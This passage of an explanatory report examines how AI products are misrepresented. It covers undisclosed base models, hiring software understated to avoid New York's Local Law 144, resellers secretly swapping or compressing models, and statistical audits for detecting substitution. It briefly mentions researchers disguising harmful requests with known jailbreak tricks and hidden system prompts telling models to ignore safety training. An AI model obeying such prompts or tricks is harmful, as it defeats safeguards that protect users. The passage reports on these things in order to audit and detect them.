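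Cursor had a fair defence against the charge that the omission was misleading. It never claimed to have trained Composer 2 from scratch, and specialists know that "continued" pretraining starts from an existing model. Cursor's training changed the weights, so Composer 2 was a new model by Sun and colleagues' definition, and the scores in the launch post were Composer 2's own. Customers also got the promised performance at the quoted price.

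But most readers of a post about "our model" would assume the company had built all of it. Investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion, and VentureBeat argues that they did so partly because they saw it as a research company. Without the base model's name, some businesses that restrict software of Chinese origin could not apply their own rules. A base model's weaknesses can survive further training, so a customer's security team would also need the name to look up what others had published about Kimi K2.5. These reasons for naming the base model seem stronger than the reasons for omitting it. The launch post misled people about where the model came from, though not about how well it worked. Cursor's omission was milder than Presto's, because Cursor had done a large part of the training itself, while Presto had built none of the technology it was then calling its own.

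VentureBeat reported that Cursor said it would name the base model next time. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also used Kimi K2.5, and the company is now training models from scratch.

### Describing a system as less automated than it is

Regulation can instead give companies an incentive to understate their use of AI. If a law applies only to AI, or only to decisions that software makes, a company can avoid it by describing its system as a simple tool that helps a person decide.

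New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. Employers who use such software must tell candidates, commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35/50 = 0.70. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

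The law defines the technology broadly. As quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the definition covers "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". But the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. The software's score has to be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several is exempt, and the employer itself describes how the recruiters use it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law applies.

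Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter interviews some of the top 50 but never opens the other 950 applications. The software alone has then rejected 95% of the applicants, even though the employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired. An inspector could check for this by asking for the logs and counting how often recruiters open a low-ranked application or go against the ranking. If they almost never do, the human control is mostly nominal.

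Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

These numbers are difficult to interpret, a problem the title *Null Compliance* refers to. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that its recruiters have enough discretion to exempt it, or may not use such software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that most of the published audits showed acceptable ratios, although other research suggests that many hiring tools do not reach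 them. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results, since lawyers may advise that breaking this law is less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination.

The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Only 3 of 12 test calls to the city's complaint line reached the right place. Applicants also can't complain about software they don't know exists. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent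 Bronx (2025) reposted.

This shows that a rule which depends on self-description will probably miss anyone who wants to avoid it, though it doesn't prove that any particular employer lied about its software. European judges have been less willing to accept a company's own account of who decides. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only calculated people's credit scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at how banks used the score in practice, and an inspector of hiring software would need to look at how employers use theirs.

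### Can a claim about "AI" be false?

"AI" has no agreed meaning. Even the EU's AI Act, which needed a definition that courts could apply, does not define the term sharply. A company accused of exaggerating might argue that nobody can therefore show its claim was false, but this does not necessarily follow.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system "may" also adapt after deployment, but does not have to. This is sensible because the weights of many chatbots stay fixed between releases, and a definition that required learning during use would exclude them.

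In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition. They count two broad approaches as inference: learning from data, and reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded, as early medical expert systems did. They exclude basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database, and simple predictions, such as forecasting a price by averaging past prices. They also exclude some long-established statistical and optimization methods, and programs that rely on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and scores each position with a programmed formula.

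These exclusions are awkward because an expert system and a chess program can both consist entirely of rules that people wrote, yet the guidelines include the expert system and exclude the chess program. Chess programs of this type were among the best-known achievements of AI research for decades. The maker of one could honestly advertise it as AI and also honestly tell a regulator that it is not an AI system. According to the guidelines, no complete list of what falls inside or outside the definition is possible. New York's law differs again because it expressly includes statistical modeling.

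The company's conclusion still doesn't follow. "Tall" has no sharp boundary either, but it is false to call a five-foot man tall for a basketball player. We can test such statements with supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s. It counts a statement containing a vague word as false if the statement is false under every reasonable precise definition of that word. Reasonable definitions of "AI" range from any program that does a task people associate with intelligence to only programs that learned from data.

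On this test Cox's claim is plainly false, because a purchased email list isn't software that detects conversations under any definition of "AI". Delphia's claim is also false. Delphia said that client data improved its predictions, but the data never entered the algorithms. Both claims would be just as untrue if the companies had advertised "statistical software" instead of "AI". The same is true of most of the serious cases, because sellers usually also say what their "AI" does.

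The bank's description of its preprogrammed chatbot as "AI-powered" is a borderline case, because it is true under a broad definition of AI and false under a narrow one. The claim can still mislead if the bank knows that customers will assume the narrow definition and therefore pay more or trust the chatbot more. To decide whether it misleads, an overseer needs evidence of how customers understood the claim, which a dictionary or statute can't supply. Global Predictions' claim of "Expert AI-driven forecasts" may be another borderline case, depending on what the company was running.

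Sellers can also settle what "AI" means in their own claims. Prosecutors say Saniger assured people that Nate did not use "dumb bots". If he did, he had already told them that he didn't mean scripts when he said AI. That would undercut any argument that a script which fills in checkout forms is AI in the broad, historical sense.

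## Hosts and resellers that serve a different model from the one named

Many customers buy access to a model from a reseller instead of the developer because the reseller charges less, accepts their method of payment or operates in a country the developer does not serve. They then depend on the honesty of two or more companies, but can usually see only the one they pay.

### From customer to model

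Resellers also go by the names relay, gateway and router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such a service handles a request. With the host's part added, there are four steps:

1. The customer's program sends the reseller a prompt, the name of a model and some settings, along with a key that identifies the customer.
2. The reseller checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with a host, and forwards the request under that account.
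3. The host runs a model and returns the answer.
4. The reseller passes the answer on and charges by the token, a unit of text that is usually a little shorter than a word.

A swap can happen at step 2, if the reseller requests a different model, or at step 3, if the host runs a different one. Encryption does not prevent this. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects each connection separately, so the reseller can read and change the request in between. The reseller can also change the answer, including the field that names the model. In a chain of resellers, the answer does not show which one made the swap, and the reseller the customer pays may not know about it. One reseller that Zhang and colleagues audited used more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of their offerings as reverse-engineered or degraded.

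The trade is large in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (China News Weekly, 2026) describes operators who buy or register subscription accounts in bulk, pool them, and sell access at a fraction of the official price. On June 8, 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some of these services pass off low-end models as high-end ones. A researcher told the magazine that nine of the more than 400 relay services her group tested had inserted malicious code.

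### What a provider can change

The simplest swap is to a cheaper or older model. A provider can also run a compressed copy of the named model, usually made by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. At 8 bits it takes up about 70 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 35, so the host needs fewer expensive chips.

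Storing a model's weights in fewer bits introduces rounding error. Suppose a group of weights lies between −1 and 1. Eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, so a weight of 0.3172 becomes about 0.3176. Four bits allow only 16 values, and the same weight becomes 0.3333. These errors may do little harm in a short answer but can build up over a long one.

A provider can also change a model's instructions without changing its weights. For one question, the official service for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counted 36 input tokens, while three resellers that Wu and colleagues tested counted about 4,400. The difference is consistent with a hidden system prompt of roughly 3,000 words, but also with false accounting. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the three resellers, and it charged customers for the extra tokens. Hidden instructions can also affect accuracy. In an early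 trial, Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly with an instruction about refusals in place, and 20 of 40 after the researchers removed it.

A host or reseller can make any of these changes to only some requests. For example, a reseller can send requests that look like tests to the genuine model, as Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. Wu and colleagues found a probable case of partial substitution at a reseller that charged the full official price. Its GPT-6 Astra matched the official service at first, but was 25 percentage points less accurate in a second test within three weeks. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said that the prize had not yet been awarded. Sending some of the requests to an older model would produce this pattern.

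### What a host saves

*KBF* (2026) identifies the price gap between flagship and budget models as the incentive for secret substitution. Suppose the named model costs a host 1 unit per request and a substitute costs a fifth as much. If the host diverts 10% of its traffic, the average cost is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The host saves 8% of its running costs. In general, diverting a share *q* of traffic to a model that costs a fraction *c* as much to run saves *q*(1 − *c*) of those costs. Even a small saving may be worth the risk to the host, because it all goes to profit. A host with $100 of revenue and $80 of running costs would cut those costs to $73.60 and raise its profit from $20 to $26.40, an increase of 32%.

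In December 2025, OpenAI charged a fifth as much per token for GPT-5-mini as for GPT-5. One reseller in Zhang and colleagues' audit sold GPT-5 at about 71% of OpenAI's price. If it had paid OpenAI's full price for every token, it would have needed to send about 36% of requests to GPT-5-mini to break even (1 − 0.8 × 0.36 ≈ 0.71). It may have had a cheaper source, such as pooled subscriptions, so a low price justifies suspicion but doesn't prove substitution.

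### The shadow API audit

The most detailed public investigation is *Real Money, Fake Models*, by Zhang and colleagues. They counted a service as a shadow API only if it sold access through its own accounts and did not publish where it got its models. This excluded resellers such as OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

Researchers started with papers accepted in 2024 at two leading conferences, ICLR and ACL, and found 2,113 with public code. Of these, 92 had code that called a language model over the internet, and 21 of those 92 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, which led to more projects and more addresses, and continued until they found no new ones. They identified 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

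Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 resellers, which they call A, E and H. All three were popular, open to the public, and offered models from every family in the study (GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek). Between September and December 2025, they compared eight models from each reseller (24 endpoints in all) with the developers' own services. Where E offered several sources for a model, they chose one labelled as official, so the results may make E look better than it is.

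The largest drop was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal test, its accuracy fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. Other models' results changed much less. For GPT-5-mini, 92% to 95% of medical questions had the same result, right or wrong, through resellers as through the official service.

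Resellers' answers were sometimes less harmful than those from the official service and sometimes more harmful. The researchers disguised harmful requests using known tricks, and a separate model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. With one trick, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 at Google and about 0.67 at the resellers. With another, GPT-5-mini at reseller A scored 0.04 instead of 0.02 on one set of requests, and 0.05 instead of 0.01 on a second set. Each of those increases is equivalent to only about two fully harmful answers, so the decrease for Gemini is much stronger evidence that something was different.

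The researchers also used fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. The table gives the closest match for each endpoint.

| Model named | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As named | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As named |
| GPT-5-mini | As named | As named | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | As named |
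| Gemini-2.5-flash | As named | As named | As named |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | As named | As named | As named |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As named | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As named | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed the test, and another three matched the named model only loosely. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the method wrongly failed endpoints that served the named model about 3% of the time. At that rate, about one of the 24 endpoints would fail even if all of them served the named model.

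Four of the eleven failures don't look like cheating, because the closest match was a model with a higher official price than the one named, which a reseller has little reason to serve in secret. Careless routing could explain these, or the test may have confused closely related models. The other seven matches were to smaller, older or non-reasoning models, which fits cost-cutting better. But the two endpoints matched to GLM-4-9B probably weren't using it for every request, since it is a small model and they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics.

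The most dramatic result involved Gemini-2.5-flash, but it passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, so they may not have swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut the amount of reasoning it could do before answering. The three accuracy figures were almost identical, so the resellers may have shared a supplier or a faulty setting. Even the failed fingerprint tests do not prove intent, and the results cover only three services over four months, not the other 14.

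### Later tests of resellers

Two later studies suggest that the problem extends beyond those three. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained a program to recognize models by their answers. It identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. It was 89% or higher for five of the nine, so many gateways seem to deliver roughly what they sell.

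Wu and colleagues compared 20 resellers' versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Nine differed noticeably on at least one model, and six of the nine differed again when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Neither study used a random sample, so these figures are not estimates for the whole market.

Paying more may help, but the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy.

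### Honest differences between hosts

Hosts that run the same published weights can still get different results. Moonshot AI, which publishes the Kimi models, has investigated this more publicly than most developers. In 2025 it released a test for hosts of Kimi K2 because customers had no easy way to check a host's quality, as it explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

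According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the test sends each host 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, such as a search engine. It measures how closely the host's copy agrees with Moonshot's own service about when to call a tool, and whether each call has the correct format. Moonshot accepts any agreement above 80%, because its own service averaged only 84% agreement with itself across repeated runs of one version of K2.

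In November 2025, ten of the twelve hosts of that version passed on agreement. The other two, Groq and Nebius, scored 70% and 51%. Several hosts formatted every call correctly, but four did so only about 72% of the time. Moonshot also tested vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running models, which formatted 76% and 73% of calls correctly. The four hosts were therefore probably running the genuine weights on ordinary software, without the extra step Moonshot recommends to force calls into the right format.

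Some of the trouble came from the files supplied with the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer who tried to reproduce Moonshot's results on vLLM advises using copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A chat template converts a conversation into the exact text that the model requires. A host with the old template could fail the test without having done anything wrong.

Moonshot replaced this test with a broader one when it released Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many complaints about poor results came from wrong settings, but that Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. The new test has six checks, including long mathematics problems that reveal damage from quantization. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before customers use them, and it plans to publish a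 leaderboard.

These checks are useful but have weaknesses. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it competes with the hosts it grades. It has also published half of the prompts in the original test, which a dishonest host could recognize and treat specially. A bad score also doesn't show whether the host made a mistake or swapped the model deliberately. The host's response to the score is better evidence of that. A host that corrects its settings, or tells customers that it runs a compressed copy, is behaving honestly. But a host misleads its customers if it knows its copy is worse and keeps advertising it as equivalent to the original, even though it names the right model.

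### The damage to safety research

Safety researchers often measure how easily people can trick a model into giving harmful answers. A researcher who tested Gemini-2.5-flash through one of the three audited resellers could have reported a harmfulness score of 0.67 when the true figure was 0.90. If the researcher then tested a safeguard through that reseller and compared the result with a published score from Google's own service, the safeguard would seem to reduce harmfulness by 0.23 even if it did nothing.

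Correcting such results is difficult. Four of the 17 services have closed, so nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Zhang and colleagues have been contacting the affected authors privately, but have not published the list of 187 papers, because most of the authors wrote their papers before the risk was widely known. This is fair to the authors, but readers cannot tell which results to doubt. Many of the results may be sound, since a study that used a shadow API did not necessarily get the wrong model.

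Zhang and colleagues estimate that if 30% of the papers needed repeating, the direct cost would be $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. This estimate leaves out later work that relied on the results. They recommend that researchers use official services where possible, and otherwise test the endpoint before and during the experiment, publish its address and the dates of use, and keep the raw answers.

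## Testing from outside which model is answering

A customer or researcher who wants to check an endpoint can usually examine only its answers. Two copies of the same model rarely give the same answer, because a model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. Always picking the most likely token removes this randomness but doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues had several hosts do this and compared the outputs with those from the same models on the researchers' own machines. Across 100 prompts the outputs never matched exactly, probably because hosts use different chips and software.

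Hosts also choose their own settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more frequent. A host may also penalize repeated words or add a default system prompt. An honest host can make any of these choices, and few hosts document them. The auditor therefore has to judge whether an endpoint's answers differ from the named model's by more than an honest host's settings would explain.

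### False alarms and power

A statistical test checks whether there is enough evidence to reject a claim, called the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the endpoint runs the named model. The false-alarm rate is how often the test rejects this claim when it is true, which wrongly flags an honest provider. Power is how often the test rejects the claim when the endpoint runs a different model.

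Suppose model A gives an odd answer to 1% of requests, and a cheaper model B to 20%. An auditor sends 100 requests to an endpoint that advertises A, and flags it if four or more answers are odd. An honest host would produce that many by chance 1.8% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The auditor would almost always catch a host that sent everything to B. But if the host sends only a tenth of its traffic to B, the share of odd answers is

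0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

and the auditor catches it only 33% of the time. Flagging the endpoint at three odd answers would raise the power to 56%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 8%. To improve one without harming the other, the auditor needs more evidence. With 400 requests and a limit of nine odd answers, the false-alarm rate stays at about 2% and the power rises to 82%.

Low false-alarm rates matter because most hosts may well be honest. If 10 of 100 hosts each divert a tenth of their traffic, the 100-request test will flag about three of them and one or two of the 90 honest hosts. About a third of the flagged hosts would be honest.

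### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor runs the model's published weights on a set of prompts to get a reference sample, sends the same prompts to the endpoint to get a second sample, and tests whether one model could plausibly have produced both. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long.

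The test needs a measure of how similar two completions are, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues used a string kernel that counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If each word is one token, "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat lay on the rug" agree in four positions out of six. Counting only exact matches would be useless, because two long completions are almost never identical.

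The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. If *k* is the kernel, *x* and *x*′ are completions from the reference *P*, and *y* and *y*′ are completions from the endpoint *Q*, then

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose two completions from the same sample agree in 20 positions on average. If the endpoint runs the named model, completions from different samples should also agree in about 20 positions, so the MMD should be about 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If completions from different samples agree in only 17, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6.

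Chance alone will move the estimate away from zero. To find out how far, the auditor can shuffle the completions between the two samples many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. It distinguished unrelated models every time, and close relatives in the Llama family about 75% of the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few customers would mind that difference.

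In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. They flagged 11 of the 31.

| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
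| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together.ai | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 flagged endpoints belonged to companies that had not told customers about any optimization that could change the output. Only Fireworks and Together had done so at the time. (Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses.) But a failed test doesn't show that the company swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's. In one published example, three of its completions gave the same publisher and year for a book, while the reference completions differed. A lower temperature than the researchers had requested could cause this. But the difference was large, and for one model it was about as large as the difference between that model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which a different company made.

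Later work found that the test can react to trivial differences and that it quickly loses power when a provider swaps only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues, who audited the shadow APIs, tried the test on endpoints whose models they knew, and it missed 19% of the complete swaps.

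### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that uses real users' questions and sends each one to the endpoint only once.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the named model. The auditor then scores every answer by how predictable it is. For each token in the answer, the local model lists the possible tokens in order of probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the token's place on that list. The auditor then ranks the endpoint's score among the 100 local ones.

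If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. Over 100 prompts, about ten of its answers should be in the least predictable tenth. If 25 are, the model or its settings are different. The auditor uses a standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, to measure how far the ranks are from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues measured each test's power, or its chance of detecting a substitution, averaged over every possible share of answers coming from the substitute, from none to all. Against a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, the rank test averaged 39% and the MMD test 21%. Against a 4-bit copy of a small Llama model, they averaged 64% and 63%. Both were nearly useless against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with the rank test averaging 86% to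 90%.

The rank test was also less prone to a false alarm caused by formatting. When the researchers tested Mistral-7B on a service run by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged it every time and the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time.

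### API-TAIL: allowing for honest settings

Earlier tests check whether an endpoint matches one reference setup, or at most two. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) instead tests the null hypothesis that the endpoint is running the named model under any one of a range of legitimate settings. The method relies on the fact that a setting such as temperature changes all the answers in a batch somewhat, while partial substitution leaves most alone and makes a few very unusual.

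The auditor needs a local copy of the claimed model, which can calculate the probability it would have given to each token in an answer. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. At each position the model's probabilities also give the expected surprisal *H* and its variance *σ*². If *s* is the actual surprisal, the score of a whole answer at temperature *T* is

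*z*(*T*) = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

where the sums run over all the tokens in the answer. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is more surprising than expected. Suppose a 30-token answer has an expected total surprisal of 24 and a standard deviation of 6. If its actual total is 27, it scores (27 − 24)/6 = 0.5, which is ordinary. If the total is 45, it scores 3.5.

Next, the auditor fits one temperature to the whole batch. The program tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. If the host uses an unusually high temperature, all its answers look too surprising at first, but a higher fitted temperature removes most of that effect. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

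If the scores followed a perfect bell curve, only about one honest answer in 740 would score above 3. Real settings produce more of these high scores, because a repetition penalty or a default system prompt doesn't act exactly like a change of temperature. Mei and colleagues therefore ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 configurations, which covered different temperatures, penalties, levels of compression and a default system prompt. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the number of high scores that at most 5% of those audits exceeded. They set the limit at the highest of these counts. For audits of 200 requests, it was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

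### One audit of 200 requests

An endpoint might advertise Qwen3.8-27B but send 10% of its requests to the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. If an auditor sends 200 different prompts, about 20 of the short answers will come from the older model, though chance can easily make it 12 or 28. The auditor does not know which answers those are.

In an honest batch, the fitted temperature averages about 0.50, the temperature the auditor requested. The older model's answers raise it to about 0.57. The higher temperature slightly lowers every score and hides a little of the evidence.

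The limit for this test is 7, so the auditor flags the endpoint if at least eight answers score above 3. Suppose the 180 genuine answers contribute one such score on average. If three in ten of the older model's answers score above 3, they contribute another six. The expected total is then seven, and the auditor catches the endpoint about 40% of the time. If six in ten of the older model's answers score above 3, the expected total is 13 and the auditor catches the endpoint about 95% of the time.

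In the experiments, the test detected this substitute 33% of the time with 200 requests. Most of the older model's answers were evidently normal for the newer model too. With 400 requests, the detection rate rose to 62%.

### How well API-TAIL worked

The researchers measured the test's false-alarm rate on 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest rate at a single endpoint was 6.9%. Nobody can be sure that all 26 were honest, but a secret substitution at one of them would have made the test look worse than it is.

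To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they generated from the claimed model. The table gives the power at 10% substitution and 200 requests. "Short" answers had at most 30 tokens. "Long" answers had up to 400 and used each provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
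| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. These are strong results for an audit that costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on one graphics chip. The results are weakest when the substitute is the previous release of the same model, which is an obvious choice for a provider that doesn't want customers to notice.

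API-TAIL almost never detected the older Qwen model when it came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers. The test's power was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the substitute. When the same model came from another host, the test detected it 69% of the time at only 10% substitution. The difference probably comes from how the two platforms run the model, so a power figure for one substitute may not hold for the same substitute elsewhere.

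API-TAIL also depends on the auditor's list of legitimate settings. When the researchers removed the five configurations with penalties from the list, the test flagged Qwen3.8-27B at its own developer's endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. That endpoint apparently applies a penalty by default. With those configurations back on the list, the rate fell to 3.5%.

The 26 endpoints did not include hosts with more unusual setups. One such host openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. An auditor relying only on the test would have accused a host that had disclosed the prompt to its customers. When answers were short, the test also passed hosts running 4-bit copies almost every time, so a customer promised full precision would need another test.

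### Why older tests lost their power

Mei and colleagues also ran versions of the MMD test and the rank test on 200 short answers with 10% substitution. When they set the thresholds high enough that neither test flagged any legitimate configuration, the power of both tests fell to zero. The MMD test also had zero power at 25% substitution with ten answers per prompt, which is closer to its original design.

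Both older tests react to any difference from the reference. Their limits therefore have to be higher than the difference that the most unusual honest setting produces, and a setting affects all 200 answers while the substitute supplies only 20. The problem is especially bad for the MMD. If a share *q* of the answers comes from a substitute *R*, it follows from the formula that

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = *q*² × MMD(*P*, *R*)

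The distance scales with the square of the fraction substituted. At 10% substitution, it is only 1% of the distance for a complete swap, and a change of temperature can produce a larger one. This scaling also helps explain why Cai and colleagues found so little power at 20% substitution, where the distance is 4% of that for a complete swap.

The rank test loses information in a different way. An answer that is less predictable than all 100 local answers gets the last rank, no matter how much less predictable it is. A high temperature also pushes honest answers toward the last ranks, so the test can't easily distinguish a high temperature from a different model. API-TAIL corrects for temperature before it counts anything. With a fixed temperature instead, its power fell to zero in three of the four main tests.

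The older tests are still useful when the auditor knows the host's settings and suspects a complete model swap, but they are a poor basis for accusing a host whose settings are unknown.

### Recognizing a model by its answers

The tests above can show that an endpoint differs from the named model, but they don't identify what it is running, which fingerprinting aims to do. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents the fingerprinting program that Zhang and colleagues used in their audit. The program sends an endpoint eight questions. Some are about the model itself, such as when its training data ends. Others are odd inputs, such as a sentence that mixes languages, or harmful requests, which are useful because models word their refusals differently.

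The program turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight lists into one fingerprint. The researchers trained the network on 42 models, each under 75 combinations of settings and system prompts. The program then identified the right model 95.3% of the time under settings and prompts that were not in the training data. Accuracy was 81% for models that the researchers had left out of training and added to the database later, which is a more realistic test for a market where new models appear every month.

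A fingerprint match shows only which model in the database is closest to the one being tested. Zhang and colleagues matched a reseller's "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, but the endpoint may have been running a similar model that was not in their database. Fingerprinting by writing style also fails to distinguish models from their compressed copies. Cai and colleagues trained several programs to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, and all the programs did about as well as random guessing.

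Further training can also hide a model's origin. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test of whether LLMmap could identify which model each of 22 suspect models came from. LLMmap ranked the right one first in five cases and in the top three in 11. It would therefore be an unreliable way to discover the base model of a product like Cursor's Composer 2.

### Asking a model its name

The simplest test is to ask the endpoint which model it is, but the answer is weak evidence. Pasquini and colleagues found that few models name themselves correctly, and those that do often give only the family. Only one of the models they tested gave its exact version. Others named another company or its model. SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, Phi-3-mini that it was GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B that it came from DeepMind. This usually happens because developers train models on text generated by other companies'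 models.

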